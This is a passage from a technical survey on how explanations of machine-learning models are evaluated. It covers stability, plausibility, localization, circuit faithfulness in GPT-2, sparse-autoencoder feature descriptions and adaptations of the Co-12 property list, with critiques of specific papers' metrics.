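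Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on data including brain recordings, smartphone movement data and Norwegian electricity demand. For Integrated Gradients, the drift between successive points in time was 0.02 on the brain recordings and 0.95 on the electricity data, giving scores of 0.98 and 0.51. So the same method can be smooth on one dataset and erratic on another. The low score may not indicate a fault, however, because the index does not account for how much the model's own output changed from hour to hour.

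They conclude that popular methods often fail, but their main table of results only weakly supports this. It lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, but drift is a distance and can't be negative. Random attributions have a lower drift over time than Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, although their drift under input noise is between 6 and 33. The columns therefore can't all use the same scale. Their own method, MCIR, has zero drift throughout, but this follows from how they constructed it and isn't an experimental finding.

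In a separate, more informative test on small photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 both under input noise and across successive versions of the model. Yet its heatmaps mainly highlighted edges, and the model's output did not fall steadily as the experimenters deleted the highest-ranked pixels. Sengupta and colleagues accept that an explanation can be reliable in their sense without being faithful.

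They also accept that the index doesn't exclude trivial explanations, since a constant explanation scores a perfect 1. They use a separate check of usefulness, which trains a simple model on the features that an explanation ranks highest. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that this simple model accounts for, so 1 is best. On artificial data they found:

| Explanation | Score for stability over time | R² |
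|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Dependent only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The average explanation, repeated for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| A constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The most useful explanation here was the least stable, so choosing by the index alone would have been a mistake. Sengupta and colleagues recommend using the index and also requiring explanations to be useful or non-trivial. But R² measures whether the chosen features predict the outcome, not whether the explanation is true to the model. A method that always returned (3, 2, 0) would name the two features that matter to the lender and do well on both measures, even if someone replaced the lender's model with one that used only postcodes.

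Sengupta and colleagues use a stricter condition in their proofs that stability can conflict with tracking a model's behaviour. The distance between two explanations must be at least some positive constant times the difference between the model's outputs. This excludes every constant explanation of a model whose output varies. But it also excludes the gradient of a linear model such as 3a + 2b, and they give that gradient elsewhere as an example of perfect stability. Scrambling the model's weights is a better way to tell the gradient from a constant explanation, because only the gradient changes.

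## Coherence and the other properties that depend on the user

An analyst can test correctness, completeness and stability by running the model, but coherence also depends on what the reader already knows or believes. Nauta and colleagues distinguish coherence from internal coherence, meaning whether the parts of an explanation fit together.

### Comparing explanations with what people expect

Researchers usually ask people in advance which parts of an input matter, then measure how much the explanation overlaps with their answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a dataset of hateful posts in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their verdicts. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists several measures of overlap, including precision, recall and *intersection over union*. The last is the number of features that appear in both the explanation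 and the annotator's answer, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose one loan officer marks only the postcode as important, and a second marks both postcode and income. The intersection over union for the four attributions is then:

| Attribution | Features named | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Income, savings | 0 | 1/3 |
| Q | Income, savings | 0 | 1/3 |
| R | Income | 0 | 1/2 |
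| S | Postcode | 1 | 1/2 |

S is far ahead when the first officer does the marking and ties with R when the second does, so the result depends on the marker. It doesn't depend on the lender's model, because the same four explanations would get the same scores if the lender switched to formula 6c, which uses only the postcode. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about all metrics that compare an explanation with prior knowledge, since that knowledge is independent of the model.

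For images, annotators outline the labelled object, and *localization* metrics compare the heatmap with that outline. The *pointing game* checks whether the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the outline, and *relevance mass accuracy* is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls inside it.

Explanations in sentences are harder to score. Many researchers use measures called BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a generated explanation shares with one written by a person. But "your savings were too low" and "you have not put enough money aside" give the same reason and have no words in common. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* says that free-text explanations have no reference answer at all. Both surveys also classify forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from an explanation, under plausibility, another name for coherence,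 but that test penalises believable falsehoods such as S.

When nobody has annotated the data, researchers sometimes compare an explanation with one from an established method. P and Q put the three features in the same order, so each would confirm the other. Nauta and colleagues treat such agreement as evidence of coherence, not correctness. This is sensible because two methods can share a fault, such as crediting a postcode that is only correlated with income. Rank correlation can also mislead as a measure of agreement. With thousands of pixels, it mostly compares pairs of unimportant ones, so it can be high or low for reasons that don't matter to readers.

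### Plausible falsehoods and implausible truths

S shows that an explanation can be coherent and false, and such explanations are easy to produce in bulk. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its output will resemble what a person would say but is not guaranteed to describe the model's reasoning.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) started from users' beliefs. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews and learned that excessive detail, contradictions and a promotional tone made the interviewees suspicious. They then prompted ChatGPT to classify reviews and justify each verdict with cues like these, aiming to mirror how users reason rather than how a classifier works internally. In a second study, 166 participants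 compared these explanations with highlighted words from a conventional classifier. On average, participants strongly preferred the written explanations and said these inspired more trust.

Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and they argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of a system. That is reasonable for a shopper who only wants help judging a review, since a good reason for suspicion is useful whether or not the model relied on it. But the extra trust could harm an auditor, who needs to know what the model does.

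Conversely, a true explanation can look wrong. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, a correct heatmap highlights the snow, so it scores badly against an outline of the dog. Similarly, S would be the correct explanation for a lender that used the formula 6c. An auditor who assumed that lenders consider income and savings would find S implausible, even though it is what the auditor needs to discover. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* notes that this flaw in judging explanations by plausibility is hard to see when the model's own reasoning is plausible, because a correct explanation then looks right too.

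*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is an incentive of the person or system giving an explanation, not a property of the explanation. The reader wants to understand how the model reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was. This is a good argument against optimising explanations for plausibility, but a weaker one against measuring it, because a reader who can't connect an explanation to anything they know may not understand it.

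Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues put plausibility, coherence and novelty on a single scale, which they call information expectedness. An explanation that contains only what readers expected gives them little reason to be curious, and they may dismiss one that is too unexpected. If this is right, the best explanation is somewhere in the middle of the scale, and a metric that rewards the greatest possible overlap with annotations favors the wrong explanations.

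### Better localization without better correctness

*Explanation-regularized training* adds a term to a model's training objective that rewards explanations with some desired quality. Researchers often judge the result by whether the explanation heatmaps concentrate more on the right object. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) checked whether correctness also improved.

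They trained two versions of the same neural network to sort brain scans by type of tumour. The dataset has 3,064 images from 233 patients, and radiologists had outlined every tumour. One version received ordinary training. For the other, the training also rewarded heatmaps that moved with the image, so that flipping a scan would flip its heatmap. Neither version had access to the tumour outlines during training. Akter and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and tested each group on networks trained without it. These are the averages over the five tests:

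| Measure | Ordinary training | Regularized training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Area under the insertion curve | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

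Localization improved on both measures and for all three tumour types. In the last three rows, which test correctness, the regularized network did better on insertion, the ordinary network did better on deletion, and the two tied on the third test. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, the insertion and deletion results were reversed. The overall differences of 0.05 are also smaller than the typical variation between the five tests, which was about 0.07. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that correctness changed.

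For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, yet the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Earlier research had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, so a heatmap that highlights healthy tissue could accurately show what the network used.

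Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one heatmap method and one training seed, and did not measure the consistency that the training rewarded. The regularized network is also a different model from the ordinary one, and it may use the tumour more. Its heatmaps could then localize better without being any more or less correct. A localization score can't distinguish this case from one where the heatmaps only look better.

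### Six more properties, with and without people

Nauta and colleagues found at least one quantitative metric for every property in Co-12, but others doubt that a computer can measure them all. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a benchmark for models that classify an input by comparing it with *prototypes*, or representative examples. ProtoScore has metrics for contrastivity, covariate complexity and confidence, three of the six properties below. Monke and colleagues leave context and coherence to user studies.

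Target sensitivity, a metric for *contrastivity*, gives a higher score when the explanations for two outcomes are further apart. Suppose the lender's score for refusal is −f. P is then (3.5, 2.5, 0) for approval and (−3.5, −2.5, 0) for refusal, which are far apart. But if the lender displays only the size of each number, the two displayed explanations are identical.

The metric also doesn't specify how far apart explanations should be. ProtoScore measures contrastivity by the average distance between prototypes in the network's internal space. For one method, this score fell from 0.43 to 0.30 across five models with progressively lower error, while the correctness score rose from 0.69 to 0.88. A test without people also doesn't show which contrast matters to the reader. For example, a refused applicant may want to know why the lender approved a particular neighbour.

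*Covariate complexity*, or how hard an explanation's features are to understand, can be measured with covariate homogeneity, which checks whether a feature learned by a network consistently matches one labelled concept, such as the beak in photographs of birds. Somebody has to choose the concepts first, so a feature that tracks something real but unlabelled gets a poor score. ProtoScore works without concept labels, because it checks whether each prototype is close to its own cluster of cases and far from the next cluster. But a tight cluster in a network's internal space may mean nothing to a loan officer, and Monke and colleagues recommend user studies as a complement. In one such test, participants try to pick out an intruder placed among several examples of a feature.

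Nauta and colleagues found only one kind of test for *composition* (the format and organisation of an explanation) that needs no participants. It measures how realistic a generated explanation is. For text, the measure can be perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the words a high probability. "We approved your loan because of your postcode" would score well even if the lender's model ignored postcodes. Perplexity also can't show whether an applicant would understand a chart better than a sentence.

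*Confidence* concerns any probability or margin of error in the explanation. A program that samples 100 random orders might put income's Shapley value at 3.55, give or take 0.1. An analyst can check the margin by repeating the calculation and counting how often the exact value, 3.5, falls inside it. A reader may mistake the margin for doubt about the loan decision, but it concerns only the sampling. ProtoScore measures confidence by the average distance from each case to its nearest prototype, which is easy to compute but doesn't test whether any stated probability is right. Calculations on the model can't show whether readers understand the figure, and Nauta and colleagues cite an argument that people are poor at estimating probabilities.

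The *pragmatism* metric for *context*, or relevance to the user, adds up the effort a user would need to follow the explanation's advice. An applicant with an income of 1 and no savings scores 3, and could reach the required 5 by raising either income or savings by two-thirds of a unit. The two pieces of advice are equally compact. If a unit of income takes three times as much effort to gain as a unit of savings, the advice to save is more pragmatic, while advice to become younger counts as infinite effort. The analyst sets these values, but an applicant with high rent and a promotion on the way would set them differently. A program can do the arithmetic, as Nauta and colleagues maintain, but Monke and colleagues are right that people must first find out what users can do.

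*Controllability* is the user's ability to correct an explanation or interact with it. One metric, *human feedback impact*, measures how much the explanation improves after users comment. Another, which a program can compute from stored records, compares the concepts in an explanation with the user's stated interests. Both need a standard of improvement. If the standard is the loan officer's approval, and the officer keeps correcting P by moving credit to the postcode, the explanation improves by that standard until it becomes S. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also use *controllability* to mean whether users feel that they have some control, which stored records don't capture.

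### Whether people perceive separate properties

If these properties depend on the user, one might expect users to tell them apart. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 167 people on 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each participant rated 12 explanations on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction.

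The five ratings largely rose and fell together. Liedeker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of the ratings that account for as much of the variation as possible. One such combination accounted for 74.1%, so they averaged the five ratings into one quality score. They compared this score with seven computed metrics, such as the number of features changed and the size of the change. Over all 85 explanations, only the "trust score", which measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other, had a clear relationship with the quality score. Their correlation was 0.307, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the quality score. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

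Combining the metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model. Random forests did best, but their average R² on explanations held back for testing was −0.47, worse than guessing the average rating every time. The best result for satisfaction on the heart-disease data was an R² of 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more made it worse. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so weaker relationships may exist.

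Some correlations were much stronger within the separate datasets. Several metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with ratings of the mushroom explanations, and others had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52 on the obesity data. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes in the first case and richer explanations in the second. However, they coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4 and don't mention reversing the codes, so the signs of the correlations are less certain than their sizes.

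An earlier study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), found somewhat more structure in 196 people's ratings of 30 explanations on seven qualities. Feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness mainly formed one factor, while understandability and complexity were largely separate from it. The seven ratings accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in overall satisfaction, far more than Liedeker and colleagues achieved with computed metrics. Part of that difference may be artificial, because the same people gave the seven ratings and the satisfaction score, and anyone who liked an explanation might rate it higher on every quality.

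Naveed and colleagues applied stricter tests to their six scales: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort). In one test, a scale counts as distinct only if its questions are more closely related to each other than the scale is to any other scale. The first five scales failed, with correlations between them of 0.87 to 0.99. Satisfaction and understandability were almost indistinguishable. Cognitive load passed, as its correlations with the other scales were only 0.21 to 0.35.

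The lists may separate properties that people don't perceive as distinct. People may form one impression of how good an explanation is and another of how much work it takes to read, which would fit the results for cognitive load and for complexity in the study by Domnich and colleagues. Five questions about quality would then get much the same answer, and averaging them would be right. The evidence on effort is not conclusive, though. Cognitive load was the only one of Naveed and colleagues' scales on which agreeing meant a worse rating, so careless answers could have made it look more distinct than it is.

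The ratings may also blur real differences. One of the five questions that Liedeker and colleagues asked was whether the model's prediction was accurate. That is not a quality of the explanation, yet the answers still varied with those to the other four questions. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a general liking for an explanation raises its rating on every question. Their design would encourage this, because participants compared the same two formats each time and could favour one throughout. To test whether people can separate two qualities, an experimenter needs explanations that differ in one and match in the other.

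The second reading is much more convincing for correctness. P and S differ in correctness regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and a participant who can't try out the model has no way to detect the difference. The first reading is stronger for coherence and context, because these properties are defined by their relation to the user. If participants can't tell "plausible" from "satisfying", a researcher who reports both needs other evidence that they are different measurements.

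## Adapting property lists to circuits, learned features and other explanations

Most metrics assume that an explanation gives each input feature a number, as P does for the loan applicant. Even for such explanations, a new kind of data can cause problems. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews six software packages that explain classifiers of time series, such as heart traces and sound recordings. Of the packages' 52 evaluation metrics, 44 can handle time series, but only two were developed specifically for them.

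Peter and colleagues also trained a network to tell female speakers from male ones by how they say "nine", and used one method to explain its predictions in two ways. High scores for moments in the recording were scattered across the signal's peaks, while the highest scores for frequencies fell within the normal pitch range for the speaker's sex. If compactness were measured by counting important features, the frequency version would probably seem far more compact, even though the model, the prediction and the method are the same.

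Explanations that don't score the input may pick out the parts of a network that perform a task, or describe in words what one part responds to.

### Testing a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of components in a neural network, and the connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an influential early example in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The task was indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56.

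Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect the repeated name, some turn attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. To run this circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

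They judged the circuit by three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is working, M is the full model, and C \ K is the circuit without the components in K.

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

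A faithful circuit can still omit part of the program, as in the case of the lender that approves anyone with either income or savings. Suppose the lender's program checks income and savings in separate parts and returns 1 for approval. For an applicant with both, a circuit containing only the income check also returns 1, so it is perfectly faithful. If an analyst removes the income check from both the circuit and the full program, the circuit returns 0 but the program still returns 1, so the completeness test reveals that the circuit is missing the savings check.

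A test of minimality has to allow for the same redundancy. In a circuit with both checks, the income check belongs even though removing it alone changes nothing, because removing it once the savings check is gone changes the result from 1 to 0. Removing a part that only read the postcode would make no difference, whatever else the analyst had removed.

The GPT-2 circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. It did worse on completeness, because although random choices of K gave small gaps, a search for the worst choices found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

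Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, which left out heads that work against the right answer and "backup" heads that take over when the main copying heads fail. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so a ranking by faithfulness alone would put this circuit first despite its known omissions.

These names don't match those in Co-12. Keeping the circuit and disabling everything else is a preservation check, which Nauta and colleagues count as output-completeness, not correctness. Wang and colleagues' completeness is closer to reasoning-completeness, because it tests whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when parts of them are disabled. Minimality combines compactness with part of correctness, since it excludes components that the model doesn't use for the task.

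### Later circuit benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. When the ratio f is 1, the circuit matches the network. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task and finding all those that affect it. They therefore split faithfulness into two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and larger is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and smaller is better.

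Suppose some parts of another lender's program add 7 points to an applicant's score and one part subtracts 1, for a total of 6. A circuit without the subtracting part returns 7, so f is 7/6. This counts as better than a perfect match under CPR but as an error of 1/6 under CMD.

Measuring f at many sizes also replaces minimality, because a method does well if its small circuits work. But neither score tests whether each component is necessary or repeats the completeness test. The circuit with only an income check would still have a perfect f of 1.

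Mueller and colleagues partly make up for this with a model they trained to implement a known circuit. They measure how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table compares some of these results with the CMD scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2.

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
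|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| A fast estimate of that effect, using values from an altered sentence | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same estimate, using average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes, which compare components without intervening | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Replacing each connection in turn did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. This reversal doesn't prove that CMD is misleading, because the columns cover different models and this slow method had fewer examples to work with. The two versions of the fast estimate are better evidence. The version that uses values from an altered sentence gets a much better CMD than the version that uses average values, but the CMD test also uses values from altered sentences, and Mueller and colleagues accept that this similarity helps. On the known circuit, the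 version with average values did slightly better.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition based on this benchmark, in which entrants improved their circuit scores by combining methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also tests circuits on kinds of sentence other than those used to find them. One method's circuit for sentences about two people, which kept 5% of GPT-2's connections, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. This is weak evidence about circuits in general, because the circuit hardly worked even on its own sentences, but it does show that a faithfulness score should be reported with a description of the inputs used to measure it. Sokol and Flach would use the term "completeness" for how well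 an explanation generalises to other inputs.

### Describing learned features

A *learned feature* is a pattern of activity inside a network, unlike an input feature such as income. It may be the activity of one neuron or come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers often have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a short description of the feature.

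Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score such descriptions on four qualities:

- *Clarity*: a language model writes texts that fit the description, and these should activate the feature more than random texts do. The score is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a fitting text activates it more than a random one.
- *Responsiveness*: the formula is the same, but the texts come from an existing collection. A language model rates whether each text expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard borderline cases.
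- *Purity*: the texts that activate the feature most strongly should all express the concept. The score is average precision, which falls when unrelated texts rank above relevant ones.
- *Faithfulness*: strengthening, weakening or reversing the feature should make the model write about the concept more often.

Responsiveness and purity are measured on the same texts but can differ widely. Suppose 10 texts express the concept and 990 don't, and 10 of the unrelated texts activate the feature more strongly than any relevant one. Responsiveness is still 0.98, because each relevant text activates the feature more strongly than the other 980 unrelated texts. Purity is only 0.33, because the 10 strongest activations all come from unrelated texts.

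Faithfulness is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), where R₀ is the share of generated texts that express the concept when the feature is off, and R is the largest share under any of the changes tried. If R₀ is 10% and R is 28%, the score is 0.2. Taking the largest share biases the score upward, since chance alone can push one of several results above R₀.

One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because most new sentences about belts didn't activate the feature. A single score could have hidden this fault. Puri and colleagues also examined an older metric, which asks a language model to predict a feature's activity from its description. The top 10% of features by that metric were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

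The scores also depend on the method used to produce the description. Descriptions based only on the words that a feature makes the model more likely to output had the highest faithfulness, 0.29 against 0.21 for the three alternatives, but the lowest clarity. A description can do well on one and poorly on the other because faithfulness concerns a feature's effects, while clarity concerns what causes it to activate.

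The feature itself can also cause a low faithfulness score. In the language model Gemma 2, descriptions of neurons scored about 0.01 and descriptions of SAE features about 0.17. A single neuron may have too little influence to change what the model writes about, even if the description of what activates it is exact. Puri and colleagues also say their measure does not suit features that suppress a concept. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies the same four metrics to descriptions written in a structured language instead of ordinary English.

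*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines "faithfulness" as how much the output changes when an experimenter alters a concept in the network's internal activity. A test for attributions can set one input to its baseline, but a concept is usually spread over many internal numbers, so Li and colleagues look for the smallest change that removes it. If the activity is (3, 1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), the concept's strength is 3 + 1 = 4. The smallest change that reduces the strength to 0 is to subtract 2 from each number, which leaves (1, −1).

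This score measures a concept's influence regardless of its label, so it would stay the same if someone labelled the pattern for income "postcode". Li and colleagues measure *readability* separately, by checking whether the words that most activate a concept have similar meanings. High readability can show that a concept is easy to name, but not that its existing name is right.

### Scoring a whole dictionary of features

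Researchers who design SAEs have mostly judged them by *sparsity* (how few features are active at once) and *fidelity* (how closely the features' sum reproduces the original activity). *SAEBench* (2025) adds separate scores for disentanglement (how well the features keep different concepts apart) and for performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which organise features in a hierarchy, were far better at disentanglement than other designs but slightly worse at fidelity, so a researcher who looked only at sparsity and fidelity could have rejected them.

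Mueller and colleagues test features more directly by swapping their values between inputs. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a feature represents the carried one, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

SAE features in Gemma 2 scored 70% on average for the variable that holds the answer to a school science question, compared with 82% for ordinary neurons and 88% for features trained specifically for that variable. The trained features had an advantage because their training maximised the same score. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer because the researchers selected both with the same procedure. The neurons' higher score counts against using SAEs to locate a variable that researchers already have in mind, though SAEs may still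 be useful for finding unexpected ones.

SAEBench's own scores need checking too, because researchers use small gains on them to justify new designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of SAEBench's evaluations by training SAEs on a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features and checking whether each evaluation's scores rise and fall with the SAEs' true quality. This applies the controlled synthetic data check to a metric instead of an explanation. A metric that fails the check would be hard to defend, but one that passes might still fail on a real language model, because the synthetic activity is a sparse sum of features by construction and real activity may not be.

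### Criteria from the philosophy of science

All these tests came from the practice of interpreting networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead start from the philosophy of science and ask which of two competing explanations people should prefer. This question matters in practice because researchers have already produced two apparently valid explanations of the same network.

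The *explanatory virtues* come from four accounts of good explanation. On a Bayesian account, an explanation's quality depends on how plausible it was before the evidence was seen and how probable it makes that evidence. Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories include accuracy, breadth and simplicity. For David Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. On nomological accounts, a good explanation uses general laws to explain particular facts.

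Deutsch's criterion reveals a weakness in R that the earlier metrics don't. An analyst who credits all 6 points to income could just as easily credit them to savings, and the explanation would be equally short and still add up to 6. P is harder to vary because its numbers are fixed once the analyst chooses to average over all orders of adding features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied the virtues to four approaches, including SAEs and circuit analysis. They found that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, unification (covering many cases with few principles) and co-explanation (accounting for several observations together). This is a fair criticism of the circuit benchmarks, which would give the same score to a circuit that handles only one type of sentence as to a mechanism the model uses everywhere.

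However, the list's philosophical origin doesn't validate it. A trained network may be messy. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit would score higher on both simplicity and faithfulness, even though it omits heads that the model can use. Simplicity is therefore better used to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well than to justify accepting one that fits it worse.

### Three adaptations of Co-12

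Other researchers have kept Co-12 as their starting point and changed it to suit new kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Kept | Left out | Added or redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models built from prototypes | All twelve | None | Correctness mainly concerns the pictures of prototypes |
| Graph networks | Forms of completeness, consistency, continuity and non-redundancy | Sparsity, and most properties concerning presentation and users | Correctness becomes agreement between general and individual explanations |
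| Attributions of uncertainty | Correctness, consistency, continuity, compactness | The other eight | Conveyance |

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, consider models that classify an image by comparing its regions with learned parts, such as a red beak. They argue that such a model's reasoning is correct, output-complete and contrastive by design, because the explanation is the calculation that produces the prediction. Researchers still need to test whether the picture shown for a prototype depicts what the network detects. A deletion test must remove every instance of the part a prototype represents, such as all four tyres of a car, because the model can recognise the part from any one of them.

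An explanation can be output-complete by design and still leave people unable to work out the output. Suppose a lender's formula used an "affordability" score from a neural network. The formula would describe the last step exactly, but nobody would know what affordability meant. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that prototype models hide the calculations of the underlying network. They cite an experiment in which people used explanations from one such model, ProtoTree, to predict its output. The participants succeeded for 43% of the images that the model classified correctly and 33% of those it got wrong.

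A more compact explanation can also be harder to understand. For example, a model that detects "sun or dog" could use one prototype for both, which would be less clear than using two.

Graph networks classify inputs made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, derive ten metrics from Co-12 for evaluating explanations of these networks. They drop sparsity because a short explanation may omit critical features, but they keep a measure of redundancy. Their correctness metric applies to networks that compare each input with learned patterns. The experimenter alters the patterns and checks whether the explanations of individual predictions change. This test has the same weakness as scrambling a model's weights, because a method that gave random explanations would do well.

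Proszewska and Siddharth found that the explanations often changed little, and they suspect that the networks were not using their patterns as intended. This is a good reason to test built-in explanations rather than assume they are correct. Explanations were also inconsistent across repeated conditions, and many patterns overlapped. On one artificial dataset with known answers, explanations of an ordinary graph network overlapped with the correct parts by 0.51, compared with 0.33 for two of the supposedly interpretable networks.

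Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to redesign one of those two, raising its overlap to 0.50. The metrics were therefore useful for diagnosis, but the overlaps are best cases, because for each experiment the researchers chose the cut-off between important and unimportant nodes that maximised the score.

Schiller and colleagues attribute uncertainty to features by running a network many times with random parts switched off, computing an attribution each time, and measuring how much each feature's score varies. If income's score varied between runs while savings' score stayed at 2.5, the method would attribute all the uncertainty to income.

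Removing the features highlighted by a correct uncertainty attribution should make the model less uncertain. But removal can also create unfamiliar inputs, which are a bigger problem here than in ordinary deletion tests because they can directly raise the model's uncertainty.

The stability scores were also hard to interpret. On a wine dataset, uncertainty attributions based on sampled Shapley values had the best continuity score, 4.5, compared with 24 to 26 for three deterministic methods. Yet repeated runs on the same wine ranked the features in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.005.

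Schiller and colleagues measure conveyance with two metrics. The first makes a feature's value unusual and checks whether the feature rises in the uncertainty ranking. The second compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how the random switching-off should affect it. On the wine data, correlations between the two metrics were between −0.11 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that the metrics capture complementary aspects of conveyance. That is plausible, but the new name covers two different qualities. The first metric relies on a prior belief about where uncertainty should come from, which makes it close to coherence, while the second concerns the method's own mathematics.

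### Whether a shared name marks a shared quality

Consistency and continuity apply fairly well to other types of explanation. Both compare one explanation with another of the same type, so a researcher mainly needs a suitable measure of distance, such as the overlap between two sets of nodes. The general idea of compactness also applies, but its units differ between types, so nobody can say whether 26 attention heads are more compact than three prototypes.

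Correctness, or faithfulness, survives least well:

| Explanation | What a test with this name measures |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Whether removing high-scoring features changes the output |
| Circuit | Whether the circuit alone reproduces the output |
| Description of a learned feature | Whether changing the feature makes the model express the described concept |
| Concept | How much the output changes when the concept is altered |
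| Prototype | Whether the picture shows what the network detects |
| Pattern in a graph network | Whether changing the pattern changes individual explanations |
| Attribution of uncertainty | Whether removing high-scoring features reduces uncertainty |

The tests differ because the explanations involve different claims. A circuit implies that the rest of the network is unnecessary for a task, while a description of a feature implies nothing about the rest of the network. All the tests relate in some way to whether an explanation is true to the model, but the 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit and the 0.17 for SAE descriptions measure different qualities. To interpret either number, a reader needs to know which claim the researchers tested.

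## Whether one explanation can have every property

A perfect score on one property can rule out a perfect score on another. Suppose correctness means that the explanation matches the model's gradient at every input, and continuity means that the explanation is the same for every input. The gradient of the lender's formula, (3 + b, 2 + a, 0), differs between applicants, so an explanation that matches it must differ too. Both scores can be perfect only if the model is linear, such as 3a + 2b, whose gradient is (3, 2, 0) for every applicant.

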